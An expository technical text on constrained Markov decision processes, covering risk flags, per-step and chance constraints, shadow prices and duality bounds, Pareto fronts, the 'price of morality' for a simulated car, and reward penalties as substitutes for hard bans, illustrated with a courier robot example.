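Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, write the risk as an undiscounted total in this way. In their model, a run ends when it enters an error state, which adds 1 to the total. Ending the run there removes the need for flagged copies but rules out any later reward. The courier would lose the 5 it earns by pushing in Plaza, so it needs the version with copies.

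Once the flag is set, further violations don't count toward the constraint, so the best policy may commit any number of them. The program can also include a second limit, on the total number of violations, which can prevent this.

Setting γ = 1 also brings back the problem of infinite and false counts. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, solve it for the case where a policy must reach each of several sets of target states with at least a given probability. They assume the process never leaves a target state, and they first delete all states from which no target is reachable. They then prove that if any policy meets the requirements, even one with memory, some stationary policy does too, and a linear program finds it.

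Their requirements are lower limits, so a limit of δ on failure becomes a requirement to reach a safe end state with probability at least 1 − δ. This requirement is stricter than the original limit if a run can continue forever without failing or reaching a safe end state.

If the reward is discounted but the risk isn't, the best policy may have to change over time, as it may whenever two discount factors differ. Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* studies this combination with a heuristic search for good deterministic policies. The finite-horizon program can handle it by multiplying the rewards at step t by γᵗ and counting every violation in full, but its guarantee covers only the steps in the program.

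### Switching once one requirement is settled

A flag lets a policy disregard a limit that it can no longer affect. This is bad if the flag records a violation, but useful if it records a completed task. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) studies problems with two tasks, each written in a formal language that can express instructions such as "visit A, then B". The policy must complete one task with at least a given probability and maximise the probability of completing the other.

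In the paper's example, the process starts in one of two states with equal probability. The policy must reach a checkpoint with probability at least 0.9 and should maximise its probability of reaching a goal.

- From the first start, one action leads to the goal for good. The other finds a checkpoint with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the start. After the checkpoint, the process also returns to the start.
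- From the second start, one action leads to the goal for good and the other leads to a checkpoint for good.

From the first start, the best policy searches until it finds the checkpoint and then goes to the goal, so it reaches both with certainty. From the second start, it goes to the goal with probability 0.2. Overall, it reaches a checkpoint with probability 0.9 and the goal with probability 0.6.

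This policy takes different actions in the same state, depending on whether it has already reached the checkpoint. A stationary policy can't do that, but it can do nearly as well by taking longer. If it goes to the goal with probability 0.001 at each visit to the first start, it can meet the requirement and reach the goal with overall probability 0.595. It then makes about a thousand choices there on average, compared with about eleven for the policy with memory, so memory matters much more if there is a deadline.

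The theorem by Etessami and colleagues doesn't apply to the original model, because the process can leave the first checkpoint. Xuan and Wang add each task's progress to the state and prove that a stationary policy is then optimal. Their linear program covers only the steps until one task is complete. After that, the policy maximises the probability of completing the other task, which is an ordinary MDP problem that they solve in advance.

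Recording progress multiplies the number of states by the number of stages in each task. One test used a grid of 20 squares, four moves, and two tasks with three and two stages, so the program had at most 20 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 480 variables. It took about 0.002 seconds to solve. The best policy randomised in only one state, which agrees with the bound of one extra action per budget.

### A cap at each step

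The finite-horizon program has separate variables xₜ(s,a) for each step, so it can also limit the risk at each step:

Σₐ xₜ(f,a) ≤ d for every t.

El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, give the example of several autonomous vehicles searching a disaster area. A safety rule may limit the probability that a vehicle is in a dangerous region at any given time. Like the value, such limits contain products of action probabilities, but they are linear in the occupancy variables if the starting distribution is known. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe instead want a policy that doesn't depend on the starting state. They use linear programming to find one with a guaranteed minimum reward, which may be below the optimum.

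A small risk at each step can add up to a large risk over a whole run. If the risk is 0.01 at each of 50 steps, the probability of at least one violation can be anywhere from 0.01, if the same runs violate at every step, to 0.5, if no run violates twice. To guarantee a probability of at most δ over T steps, the designer can cap the risk at each step at δ/T, though this may be stricter than necessary. Adding a flag to the state to record whether a violation has occurred gives the exact probability.

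The earlier example with 100 states, 5 actions and 50 time points had 24,600 variables. Caps on one state add at most 50 inequalities, and a flag for the first violation doubles the number of variables to 49,200. A rule that must hold with certainty at every step is a hard ban, so it needs no caps.

### Limits on every run

Some limits are above zero but must hold on every run, such as the amount of fuel in a tank. To obey such a limit without being too restrictive, a policy has to take into account how much has already been used.

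Suppose a drone has one spare unit of charge. In the first step, a headwind uses one unit with probability 0.5. In the second step, the drone can take a photo, which earns a reward of 10 and uses one unit. A policy with memory of the first step can wait to see whether the unit is left and take the photo only if it is. This policy has value 5 and never uses more than one unit. If the state doesn't include the charge, a stationary policy that never uses more than one unit can't take the photo, so its value is 0.

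If the limit of 1 unit applies to the expected charge used instead, the drone may take the photo half the time regardless of the wind, because the wind uses 0.5 units on average. The value is again 5, but the drone uses more than 1 unit in a quarter of runs. Lowering the limit enough to prevent this means setting it to 0.5, which rules out the photo altogether. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that the value lost this way can be arbitrarily large, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

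The remedy is to add the feature count so far to the state. Every state in which the count is over the limit is then forbidden, and the problem is again an ordinary MDP. The paper builds the list of states forwards from the start, adding only those reachable through actions that can't immediately break the limit.

The size of the new model depends on the number of possible totals. If costs are nonnegative whole numbers and the limit is 20, there are at most 21 permitted totals, so the warehouse model grows from 10,000 to at most 210,000 states. With arbitrary costs, the number of totals can double at every step. The problem is NP-hard even with one state and one limit, because the knapsack problem is a special case. With two limits, even finding a permitted policy is NP-hard.

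Rounding the totals reduces the number of distinct totals. In the paper's experiments, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while a rounded version that could exceed the limit by up to 10% took two seconds for 100 steps. Giving the rounded version a slightly lower limit guarantees that no run exceeds the original limit. Even a small reduction in the limit can greatly reduce the value. For example, if the drone has 0.99 spare units instead of 1, it can never take the photo. But in the experiments the loss was small.

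### Limits on most runs

A chance constraint requires the total count to stay within a limit d with probability at least 1 − δ. This is often closer to what people want from a budget, but it isn't a linear constraint on the original occupancy measure, because that measure doesn't determine whether a policy satisfies it.

The two robots described earlier have the same occupancy measure x. One tosses a coin at each visit to Plaza to decide whether to push or circle, and the other draws its policy at the start. The first visits Plaza more than ten times in about one run in 2,000, and the second does so in one run in 12. No constraint on x alone can permit the first robot and exclude the second.

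Adding the total cost to the state also solves this problem. The program can then count the first time the total exceeds d, as it counted the first violation, and limit the probability of this event to δ. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) mentions 2011 work by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor that tracked totals for this purpose. The approach needs a model of how costs arise step by step. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) considers decisions for which analysts lack such a model and can estimate only the distribution of the total cost.

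If there are many possible totals, exact solutions are again impractical. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time approximation for chance constraints. Its algorithm gives the policy an allowance of risk. At each step, the policy assigns a new allowance to each possible next state, and the average of these, weighted by the transition probabilities, may not exceed the old allowance. By rounding the allowances, the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy that exceeds the limit on the total and the permitted probability by at most a small chosen amount. The method also works for a fixed number of constraints of different types, such as a limit on an average together with a limit on every run.

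In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) ask how much data a chance constraint requires when the transition probabilities are unknown. They show that the current state, the remaining budget and the time are enough to compute the probability of a violation. Their method rounds the starting budget down and each cost up, so rounding can only overstate the risk. The method may therefore reject a safe policy whose total cost is often just below the limit.

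For a reward error of ε and a safety margin of ρ in the violation probability, the necessary number of samples grows like

|S| |A| [ 1/((1−γ)³ε²) + 1/((1−γ)ρ²) ],

apart from logarithmic factors, if each action has only a few possible next states. Lu and Yi also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The part that depends on ε is the same as for an ordinary MDP, so the chance constraint doesn't make the reward harder to learn. The result assumes that a solver can find the best policy once the data are in, and Lu and Yi don't claim that this step takes polynomial time.

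## How much reward do the constraints cost?

The cost of a constraint is the best value without the constraint minus the best value with it. The courier's best value without any rules is 10, so the rules from the earlier examples have the following costs:

| Rule | Best value | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never wait in Plaza | 10 | 0 |
| At most 0.25 expected visits to Plaza | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Never push | 8 | 2 |
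| Never enter Plaza | 5 | 5 |

The loss in reward is never negative, and it is zero if some optimal policy already obeys the rule, as with the ban on waiting. The loss is the difference between the value of the best policy without the rule and the value of the best policy that obeys it, so it already accounts for any detour or change of plan that softens the rule's effect.

### The best value as a function of the budget

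Let V(b) be the best value when the budget is b. For the budget on visits to Plaza, the long route has a count of 0 and a value of 5, the middle route has 0.1 and 7, and the short route has 0.4 and 10, if the robot always pushes in Plaza. Mixing neighbouring routes gives the rest:

| Budget b | Routes in the best policy | V(b) | Gain per unit of extra budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | long and middle | 5 + 20b | 20 |
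| 0.1 to 0.4 | middle and short | 6 + 10b | 10 |
| above 0.4 | short | 10 | 0 |

In every finite problem, V(b) is nondecreasing, concave and piecewise linear wherever the budget is feasible. It is nondecreasing because a larger budget permits every policy that a smaller one permits.

V is concave in the budget. The average of the best occupancy measures for two budgets b and c is also in the occupancy polytope. Its expected feature count is at most (b + c)/2, and its value is the average of V(b) and V(c), so V((b + c)/2) is at least that average. The same argument works for any other weights. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) use it in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* to prove concavity even for continuous states and actions.

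V(b) is piecewise linear, which we can see by plotting each deterministic policy as a point, with its count on the horizontal axis and its value on the vertical axis. Randomised policies fill in the polygon around these points. V(b) follows the upper edge of the polygon to its highest point and stays level from there. The polygon has finitely many sides, so V(b) has finitely many pieces.

Concavity means that each further cut in risk loses at least as much reward per visit avoided as the one before. The courier can avoid 0.3 of its 0.4 expected visits by switching from the short route to the middle one, which lowers its expected reward by 3, or 10 per visit avoided. Avoiding the remaining 0.1 requires the long route, which lowers the reward by another 2, or 20 per visit avoided. The rate rises because an optimal policy first gives up the visits that earn the least.

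This pattern depends on randomisation. If the robot may use only deterministic policies, the best value is 5 for budgets below 0.1, rises to 7 at 0.1, and rises to 10 at 0.4. Tightening the budget from 0.4 to 0.39 lowers the best value by 3, and tightening it further to 0.1 does not lower it any more.

Randomisation can also remove a policy from the curve. If the middle route's reward were 5.5 instead of 6.5, its value would be 6. But a robot that takes the short route a quarter of the time and the long route the rest of the time has the same count as the middle route, 0.1, and a value of 6.25. V(b) would then rise from 5 to 10 with a constant slope of 12.5, and the middle route would never be worth taking.

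Other control problems may not have such a regular curve. *Multiplier Sensitivity in Isoperimetric Optimal Control* (2026) considers nonlinear systems that must use an exact total amount of some resource. The best value need not be concave or differentiable in that total, partly because the achievable outcomes may not form a convex set.

### The shadow price

The slope of V(b) is the shadow price of the budget. It comes from the dual program, which gains a variable λ ≥ 0 for the budget:

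minimise Σ μ(s) v(s) + λb subject to v(s) ≥ r(s,a) − λφ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a.

For a fixed λ, these are the Bellman inequalities of an ordinary MDP in which each unit of φ reduces the reward by λ. Let L(λ) be the best value in that MDP. For every λ ≥ 0, the sum L(λ) + λb is an upper bound on V(b), and by strong duality the lowest of these bounds equals V(b).

For the courier, L(λ) is the largest of 10 − 0.4λ, 7 − 0.1λ and 5, one for each route. Setting λ to 0, 10 and 20 gives the bounds 10, 6 + 10b and 5 + 20b, which are the three lines in the table above. V(b) is the lowest of them at each b. A small change in b usually leaves the same λ optimal, so V(b) changes by λ per unit of budget.

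*Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves a similar result for long-run average costs. Its counterpart of L(λ) also consists of straight lines, one for each deterministic policy, with slopes that depend on the policies' counts. Solving one ordinary MDP therefore shows whether to raise or lower λ. With a budget of 0.25 and λ = 5, the courier's best route is the short one, whose count of 0.4 is over budget, so λ must rise. At λ = 15, the best route is the middle one, whose count of 0.1 is under budget, so λ must fall. At λ = 10, the two routes are equally good, and a mix of them uses exactly the budget.

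At a budget of exactly 0.1, where two pieces of the curve meet, every λ from 10 to 20 is optimal. Increasing the budget from there raises the reward by 10 per unit, while reducing it lowers the reward by 20 per unit. A solver that reports a single shadow price may return 20, and an engineer who plans to relax the budget will then expect twice the actual gain. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) therefore treats any optimal multiplier as an upper bound on the gain and recommends using the smallest. This problem arises easily in practice because a designer may well choose a budget that just permits a particular deterministic policy.

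The shadow price also depends on the units of the count. If a paper multiplies all counts by 1 − γ but leaves the value unchanged, its shadow prices are 1/(1 − γ) times as large. With γ = 0.8, the courier's shadow price of 10 per visit becomes 50.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calculates a shadow price for a simulated factory that can run on dirty or clean energy. Without a limit on emissions, the factory's best discounted profit is 273.0. A budget of 31.35 tons of carbon dioxide, 30% of what the factory emits without a limit, lowers the profit to 186.4. The shadow price is 1.20 per ton.

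Clean energy costs 3 more per unit of output and emits 2.5 tons less, so each ton avoided costs 1.2. The whole cut of about 73 tons costs 86.6, or 1.18 per ton, so the curve is almost straight over this range. It must become steeper once the factory runs entirely on clean energy, because further cuts then mean producing less. A unit made with clean energy sells for 10, costs 5 to make and emits 0.5 tons, so giving it up loses a profit of 5 and can cost as much as 10 per ton avoided.

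### Two bounds

A concave curve lies on or below each of its tangents. If λ is the shadow price at budget b, then for any other budget b′,

V(b′) ≤ V(b) + λ(b′ − b).

Let N be the count of the best policy without the budget. Setting b′ = N gives the first bound:

cost of the budget ≤ λ(N − b).

The shortfall, N − b, is how much more the unrestricted policy would use than the budget allows. With a budget of 0.25, the courier's shortfall is 0.15 and its shadow price is 10, so the bound is their product, 1.5, which equals the reward lost. With a budget of 0.05, the best value is 6 and the reward lost is 4, but the bound is 20 × 0.35 = 7. The bound is too high because it applies the shadow price at the final budget to the whole shortfall, although the earlier cuts to the budget lost less reward per unit. For the factory, the bound is 87.8 and the reward lost is 86.6.

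The same inequality shows that tightening a budget by δ reduces the optimal reward by at least λδ. If the courier's budget falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the shadow price gives a lower bound of 2 on the loss, and the actual loss is 2.5. For large changes, the shadow price can therefore overstate the gain from relaxing a budget and understate the loss from tightening it.

Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, extend this bound to changes in the starting distribution. The inequalities of the dual program contain neither the budget nor the starting probabilities. A solution v and λ for one problem therefore also satisfies them for any other budget b′ and starting distribution μ′, which gives the upper bound

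Σ μ′(s) v(s) + λb′.

For the courier with a budget of 0.25, λ = 10, v(Depot) = 6 and v(Plaza) = 5 − 10 = −5. If a tenth of all runs now start in Plaza, the bound is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 5 + 2.5 = 7.4, which equals the new best value. If a fifth start there, the bound is 6.3 and the best value is 6. If half start there, the bound is still 3, even though no policy can meet the budget, because those starts alone use 0.5.

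Tercan and Ozay compare this method with two others and find that it gives the tightest upper bounds. It requires solving only one program, but it doesn't give a lower bound. For long-run averages, *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) likewise uses the optimal multipliers to bound how much the best reward changes with the budgets.

The second bound limits the shadow price itself. Suppose that some policy π̄ stays below the budget with a margin ξ > 0, called its slack. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove that

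λ ≤ (V(b) − V(π̄)) / ξ.

The proof takes one line. L(λ) is at least what π̄ earns when each unit of φ costs λ, so

V(b) = L(λ) + λb ≥ V(π̄) − λ(b − ξ) + λb = V(π̄) + λξ.

With the courier's budget of 0.25, the long route has value 5 and slack 0.25, which gives λ ≤ 3.5/0.25 = 14. The middle route has value 7 and slack 0.15, which gives λ ≤ 1.5/0.15 = 10. The true λ is 10, so the second bound is exact.

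*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* provides another test, an engine replacement model with a budget of 0.2 on normalised replacements. The best value within this budget is 4.6727. Never replacing the engine has value 3.4545 and slack 0.2, so the bound on the shadow price is 1.2182/0.2, or about 6.091. The shadow price is 6.0909, and raising or lowering the budget slightly gives the same slope. The bound matches the shadow price because V(b) is a straight line between budgets of 0 and 0.2.

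An engineer can also bound the cost before solving the constrained program, given the best unrestricted policy and one safe policy. Averaging their occupancy measures so that the count is exactly b gives a permitted policy. Its value implies that

cost ≤ (V(N) − V(π̄)) × shortfall / (shortfall + slack).

For the courier with a budget of 0.25 and the long route as the safe policy, this is 5 × 0.15/0.4 = 1.875, not far above the true loss of reward, 1.5.

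The bound on λ becomes useless as the slack ξ approaches zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two values differ by at most 1/(1−γ), so λ is at most 1/((1−γ)ξ). With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 0.1, the bound on the shadow price λ is 1,000. If the courier's budget for visits to Plaza is zero, no policy has any slack, and every λ of 20 or more is optimal.

### The cost of banning an action

A hard ban has no budget to vary, but its cost also follows from the dual program. Let v′(s) be the best value achievable from state s under the ban, and define the advantage of an action as

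A′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v′(s′) − v′(s).

This is what the decision maker gains by taking a once in s and obeying the ban from then on, compared with obeying it throughout. Let x* be the occupancy measure of the best unrestricted policy. The identity behind the dual program holds for any numbers v(s), so we can put v′ into it and subtract the result from the value of x*:

cost of the ban = Σ x*(s,a) A′(s,a).

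A permitted action can't have a positive advantage, because v′ is the best value achievable with the permitted actions, so only banned actions can add to the reward lost to the constraints.

If the courier may not push, then v′(Plaza) = 0 and v′(Depot) = 8. Pushing has an advantage of 5 and the short route has an advantage of 0. The unrestricted policy pushes 0.4 times on average, so the ban reduces the expected reward by 0.4 × 5 = 2. If the short route were closed, the courier would take the middle one and push only 0.1 times, and the ban would reduce the expected reward by 0.5. A ban on a very useful action can therefore reduce the reward only slightly if the decision maker would rarely take that action.

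If the ban makes other choices of the unrestricted policy suboptimal, the banned action's share of the sum is only an upper bound on the lost reward. Suppose that waiting in Plaza has a reward of −10 instead of 0. Without pushing, the robot's best route is the middle one, with value 6.5 − 1 = 5.5. Pushing has an advantage of 15, so its share is 0.4 × 15 = 6. The short route has an advantage of −1.5 because it is now worse than the middle one. The ban therefore lowers the optimal value by only 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, because the robot avoids part of the loss by changing its route.

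The reward lost to a state ban is easier to calculate from the gaps in the unrestricted dual program. An action's gap is the amount by which it falls short of the best action in its state. The loss is the sum of these gaps, weighted by the occupancy measure of the best policy that obeys the ban. If the courier may not enter Plaza, it takes the long route once, and the gap of that route is 5.

### Several constraints at once

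Two rules together can lower the best policy's value by less than the sum of their separate reductions. For the courier, the ban on pushing alone lowers the value by 2, and the budget of 0.25 on visits alone lowers it by 1.5. Under both rules, the best policy takes the short route half the time and the middle route the other half, and always waits in Plaza. Its value is (8 + 6.5)/2 = 7.25, so the two rules together lower the value by 2.75 instead of 3.5.

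The ban and the budget together reduce the reward by less than the sum of their separate reductions, because a robot that visits Plaza less often loses less by not pushing there. After the budget has cut the visits to 0.25, adding the ban reduces the reward by only 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. If the ban comes first, Plaza is worth less to the robot, so adding the budget reduces the reward by only 0.75. The ban also halves the budget's shadow price, from 10 to 5.

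Two rules can also reduce the reward far more together than separately. Suppose a second street offers the courier the same reward and risk as the short route. If either street is closed, the courier can use the other and loses no reward. Closing both forces it onto the middle route and reduces its reward by 3. Testing one rule at a time would not reveal this loss. In the worst case, two rules that each leave the reward unchanged on their own leave no permitted policy when combined.

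The reward lost to a rule therefore depends on whether we measure the loss from adding it when there are no other rules or the gain from dropping it while the others stay. With the ban on pushing and the budget both in force, dropping the ban would recover 1.25 and dropping the budget would recover 0.75. With both streets closed, reopening either one would recover the full 3. For an existing system, the gain from dropping a rule is usually the relevant measure, and computing it takes one extra linear program for each rule.

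For budgets, shadow prices give a bound on the joint cost that does add up. With several budgets, the best value is a concave function of all of them together, and the tangent argument gives

joint cost ≤ λ₁ × shortfall₁ + λ₂ × shortfall₂ + …,

where all the prices come from the program that includes every budget. Take the earlier example with limits of 0.25 on visits and 0.1 on pushes, whose best value is 7.75. Each limit alone costs 1.5, but together they cost 2.25. Both shadow prices are 5 in the joint program, and the shortfalls are 0.15 visits and 0.3 pushes. The bound is 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25, which is exact here.

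### The full trade-off surface

If the budgets are still undecided, it helps to know the trade-off surface, or Pareto front. This is the set of achievable combinations of reward and counts where no policy can improve one quantity without making another worse. With one count, it is the rising part of the curve V(b).

For the courier with separate counts of visits and pushes, the surface has two flat pieces. The corners of the first piece are the four policies that can reach Plaza, and its shadow prices are 5 per visit and 5 per push. The second piece is a triangle whose corners are the long route and the two policies that use the middle route, and its shadow prices are 15 per visit and 5 per push. If only visits are limited, the robot pushes on every visit, so the two prices on each piece add up to the slopes found earlier, 10 and 20.

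*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) describes this geometry for discounted problems in which every state has a positive starting probability. The achievable combinations form a convex polytope whose vertices come from deterministic policies, and the surface lies on its boundary. The policies at two neighbouring vertices on the boundary usually differ in the action for just one state. Exceptions have probability zero if the rewards and transition probabilities are drawn from a continuous distribution.

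Li and colleagues use this to search the surface step by step:

1. Solve one ordinary MDP, with some positive weight on each quantity, to find a first efficient vertex.
2. Evaluate all the deterministic policies that differ from it in one state, and discard those that another one beats or equals on every quantity.
3. Work out which faces of the polytope meet at the current vertex, and keep the efficient ones.
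4. Repeat from each new vertex on those faces.

A model with 100 states and 5 actions in each has 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, but each policy has only 400 neighbours to check. With three or more quantities, some of the faces between efficient vertices may not be efficient, so knowing the efficient vertices isn't enough. A vertex may also touch the rest of the surface only along an edge. The third step deals with these cases.

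Luo and Pappas prove similar results for long-run averages in unichain models. The surface is continuous and piecewise linear. It is also useful when the overall objective isn't a weighted sum, for example because more frequent transmission can wear out a sensor's hardware at an accelerating rate. The best policy still lies on the surface as long as the overall objective gets worse whenever any one of the quantities does. In their sensor example, Luo and Pappas can find the exact surface without solving any MDP, because they know every vertex is a threshold policy.

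The search takes time in proportion to the number of efficient vertices, which can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of states, even with only two quantities to trade off. Etessami and colleagues construct models with n states in which the trade-off curve between the probabilities of reaching two targets has at least n^(c log n) vertices, for some constant c > 0. They start from a known family of route-planning problems in which each road has two costs, and turn those costs into small probabilities of ending up at one target or the other.

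One linear program still finds the best value for any single budget in polynomial time, even though the complete curve can be too long to write down. Etessami and colleagues also show how to approximate the curve in time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε. For every achievable pair of probabilities, the approximation contains a pair within a factor of 1 + ε of it on both targets, which is usually accurate enough for choosing a budget.

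### The price of morality

Svegliato and colleagues measured how much reward a simulated self-driving car loses under constraints derived from three simplified ethical theories. Two of the theories give the bans described earlier. Divine command theory forbids certain states, and virtue ethics permits only the actions of a moral exemplar. The third theory concerns prima facie duties, which can conflict and aren't absolute. Neglecting a duty incurs a penalty, and the constraint is that the expected total penalty may not exceed a tolerance.

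This budget is a single linear inequality. The definition of the duties sums penalties without discounting, but the inequality uses discounted visits. It therefore gives less weight to duties that the car neglects late in a trip, which makes it looser than the definition.

The car drives between places in a city on streets, county roads and highways, with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour respectively. Once it has seen the pedestrian traffic on a road, it drives 10 miles per hour below the limit ("low" speed), at the limit ("normal") or 10 above it ("high"). The reward reflects the time taken. A turn takes 5 seconds, each 10 mile per hour change in speed takes 2 seconds, and waiting anywhere except at the destination takes 120 seconds.

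The "price of morality" is the loss in value compared with a car that follows no ethical rules, given here as a percentage of that car's value for three trips:

| Rule | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high speed | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| No high speed, and no normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
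| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Cautious exemplar | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Cautious exemplar who also avoids highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The cautious exemplar drives at normal speed in light traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic. The rule in the second row also permits low speed in light traffic, which only wastes time. The two rules come from different ethical theories but reduce reward by the same amount on every trip.

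The last row shows how much the reward lost to a rule depends on the alternatives. Avoiding highways and crowded places increases the loss by 72 percentage points on the second trip but by only about 2 on the third, presumably because the third trip has another route that is nearly as fast.

The rows for duties agree with the concavity of V(b), because on every trip each additional three units of tolerance recover less reward than the previous three. One duty is to avoid low speed in light traffic, and the other is to avoid high speed, as well as normal speed in heavy traffic. With a tolerance of zero, the car would have to drive exactly like the cautious exemplar, so the exemplar's row can stand in for the missing zero-tolerance row. The first three units of tolerance then reduce the loss of reward on the first trip by 5.06 percentage points, the next three by 4.11 and the last three by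 4.05. The reductions are 5.83, 4.72 and 4.65 for the second trip, and 3.62, 2.93 and 2.50 for the third.

The car's behaviour also fits the theory of budgets. Without ethical rules, it takes the shortest route at high speed. With a tolerance of 9, it takes the same route and uses up the tolerance on the first road. There it randomises between normal and high speed in light traffic and drives at normal speed in heavy traffic. On the remaining roads, it drives as the cautious exemplar would.

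Percentages like these depend on where the reward scale has its zero. If the courier earned an extra 1 at every step forever, even after the job had ended, the value of every policy would rise by 1/(1−γ) = 5 and no decision would change. The ban on pushing would still lower the best value by 2, but that would be a 13% reduction instead of 20%. If the courier instead lost 2 at every step, its best value would be 0 and the percentage would be undefined. Travel time has a natural zero, so the car's percentages have a fairly clear meaning, but even they would shrink if every trip included a five-minute walk to the car. The difference between the two values, in units of reward, doesn't depend on where the zero is.

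Svegliato and colleagues define the price of morality as the largest difference in value over all states, rather than the difference at the start state. If the courier may not push, it loses 2 in value from Depot and 5 from Plaza, so the price is 5, even though the courier always starts at Depot. This definition is useful to an operator who doesn't know where runs will start, because the expected loss over any mix of starting states is at most the loss from the worst state. But the largest difference can also come from a state that the agent never visits, where the programmer filled in a poor action.

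With a limit on expected feature counts, the largest loss of reward from any starting state is harder to interpret, because the best policy can depend on the starting distribution. A policy that is optimal for one starting distribution may earn less from another state than a policy designed for that state under the same limit. The largest loss then combines the reward lost to the limit with the reward lost because the policy was designed for a different start.

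Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein's *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* plots the price of morality against the tolerance in an example where a car with right of way can either continue or let another car merge. The optimal policy sometimes changes while the price stays the same. This may be because the price is defined as the largest loss in any state, so a new action in one state doesn't affect it if the largest loss occurs in another.

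## Can penalties in the reward replace the constraints?

Designers often add a rule to an MDP by subtracting points for each violation, because any ordinary MDP solver or learning algorithm can then handle it. With a penalty of λ per unit of φ, the reward becomes

r(s,a) − λφ(s,a).

The dual program for a budget contains the same reward, with the shadow price as λ. With a penalty, the designer instead fixes λ in advance and drops the constraint.

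If φ counts the courier's visits to Plaza, the courier takes the short route when λ is below 10, the middle route when λ is between 10 and 20, and the long route when λ is above 20. Any penalty above 20 therefore has the same effect as a ban on Plaza. No penalty can reproduce a budget of 0.25, because the best policy under that budget takes the short and middle routes half the time each. These two routes tie only at λ = 10, where the reward does not favour an even mix over any other.

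| Budget on Plaza visits | Optimal λ in the dual program | Penalties that select only the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 or more | above 20 |
| 0.1 | 10 to 20 | between 10 and 20 |
| 0.25 | 10 | none |
| 0.4 | 0 to 10 | below 10 |

A fixed penalty works if the dual program has a range of optimal values of λ, because other policies can tie with the best one only at the ends of the range. If the budget is zero, the range has no upper end, because no policy can go below the budget.

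### Penalties large enough for a ban

In a finite MDP, a large enough penalty can replace any hard ban that some policy obeys. Let V₀ be the best value under the ban. A deterministic policy π that breaks the ban has a count N(π) above zero, and its penalised value, V(π) − λN(π), is below V₀ as soon as

λ > (V(π) − V₀) / N(π).

There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so one λ can exceed all these ratios. Randomised policies need no separate check, because their occupancy measures are averages of the deterministic policies' occupancy measures.

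For the courier, the ratio is 5/0.4 = 12.5 for "short, then push" and 2/0.1 = 20 for "middle, then push". The less risky route needs the larger penalty because the robot incurs it less often. If the middle route led to Plaza only once in a million trips, its value would be about 6.5 and its discounted count 0.8 × 10⁻⁶, so the penalty would have to exceed 1.5/(0.8 × 10⁻⁶), or about 1.9 million. Delay also raises the penalty needed. With γ = 0.9, an action that earns 1 now and is certain to cause a violation 50 steps later is worth taking unless the penalty is above 194.

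*Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) uses the same finiteness argument for a more general rule. It calls a policy ethical if it achieves the highest possible score both for respecting norms and for praiseworthy actions. If such a policy exists, some finite weight on the ethical score makes every optimal policy ethical. The agent's own reward then decides among the ethical policies.

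Their example is a robot whose path is blocked by garbage. It earns 20 for reaching its goal and loses 1 at every other step. Its ethical score falls by 10 if it pushes the garbage onto another agent and rises by 10 if it pushes the garbage into a wastebasket. Three policies are optimal for some weight:

| Behaviour | Own reward | Ethical score | Weights for which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
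| Throws the garbage aside regardless of the other agent | 4.67 | −5 | up to 0.52 |
| Only avoids hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Uses a wastebasket | 0.59 | 2.4 | 0.7 and above |

Moving from the second policy to the third lowers the agent's own reward by 0.84 and raises the ethical score by 1.2, so the weight must exceed 0.84/1.2 = 0.7. With a weight of 0.71, a standard learning algorithm settled on the third policy in fewer than 1,500 runs.

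If the robot can do something praiseworthy only by breaking a norm, no policy scores highest on both objectives, so the theorem doesn't apply. Finding the smallest sufficient weight also requires computing the trade-offs between the two objectives, which is more work than solving one linear program with the ban.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty also suffices for deterministic systems with continuous states, under mild assumptions. The system must start in a state from which it can avoid failure forever. Larger penalties leave the optimal policy unchanged, so in theory the designer can choose a huge number. In practice, a huge penalty can make a learning algorithm explore badly and cause numerical errors. Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, but note that it is often impossible to compute.

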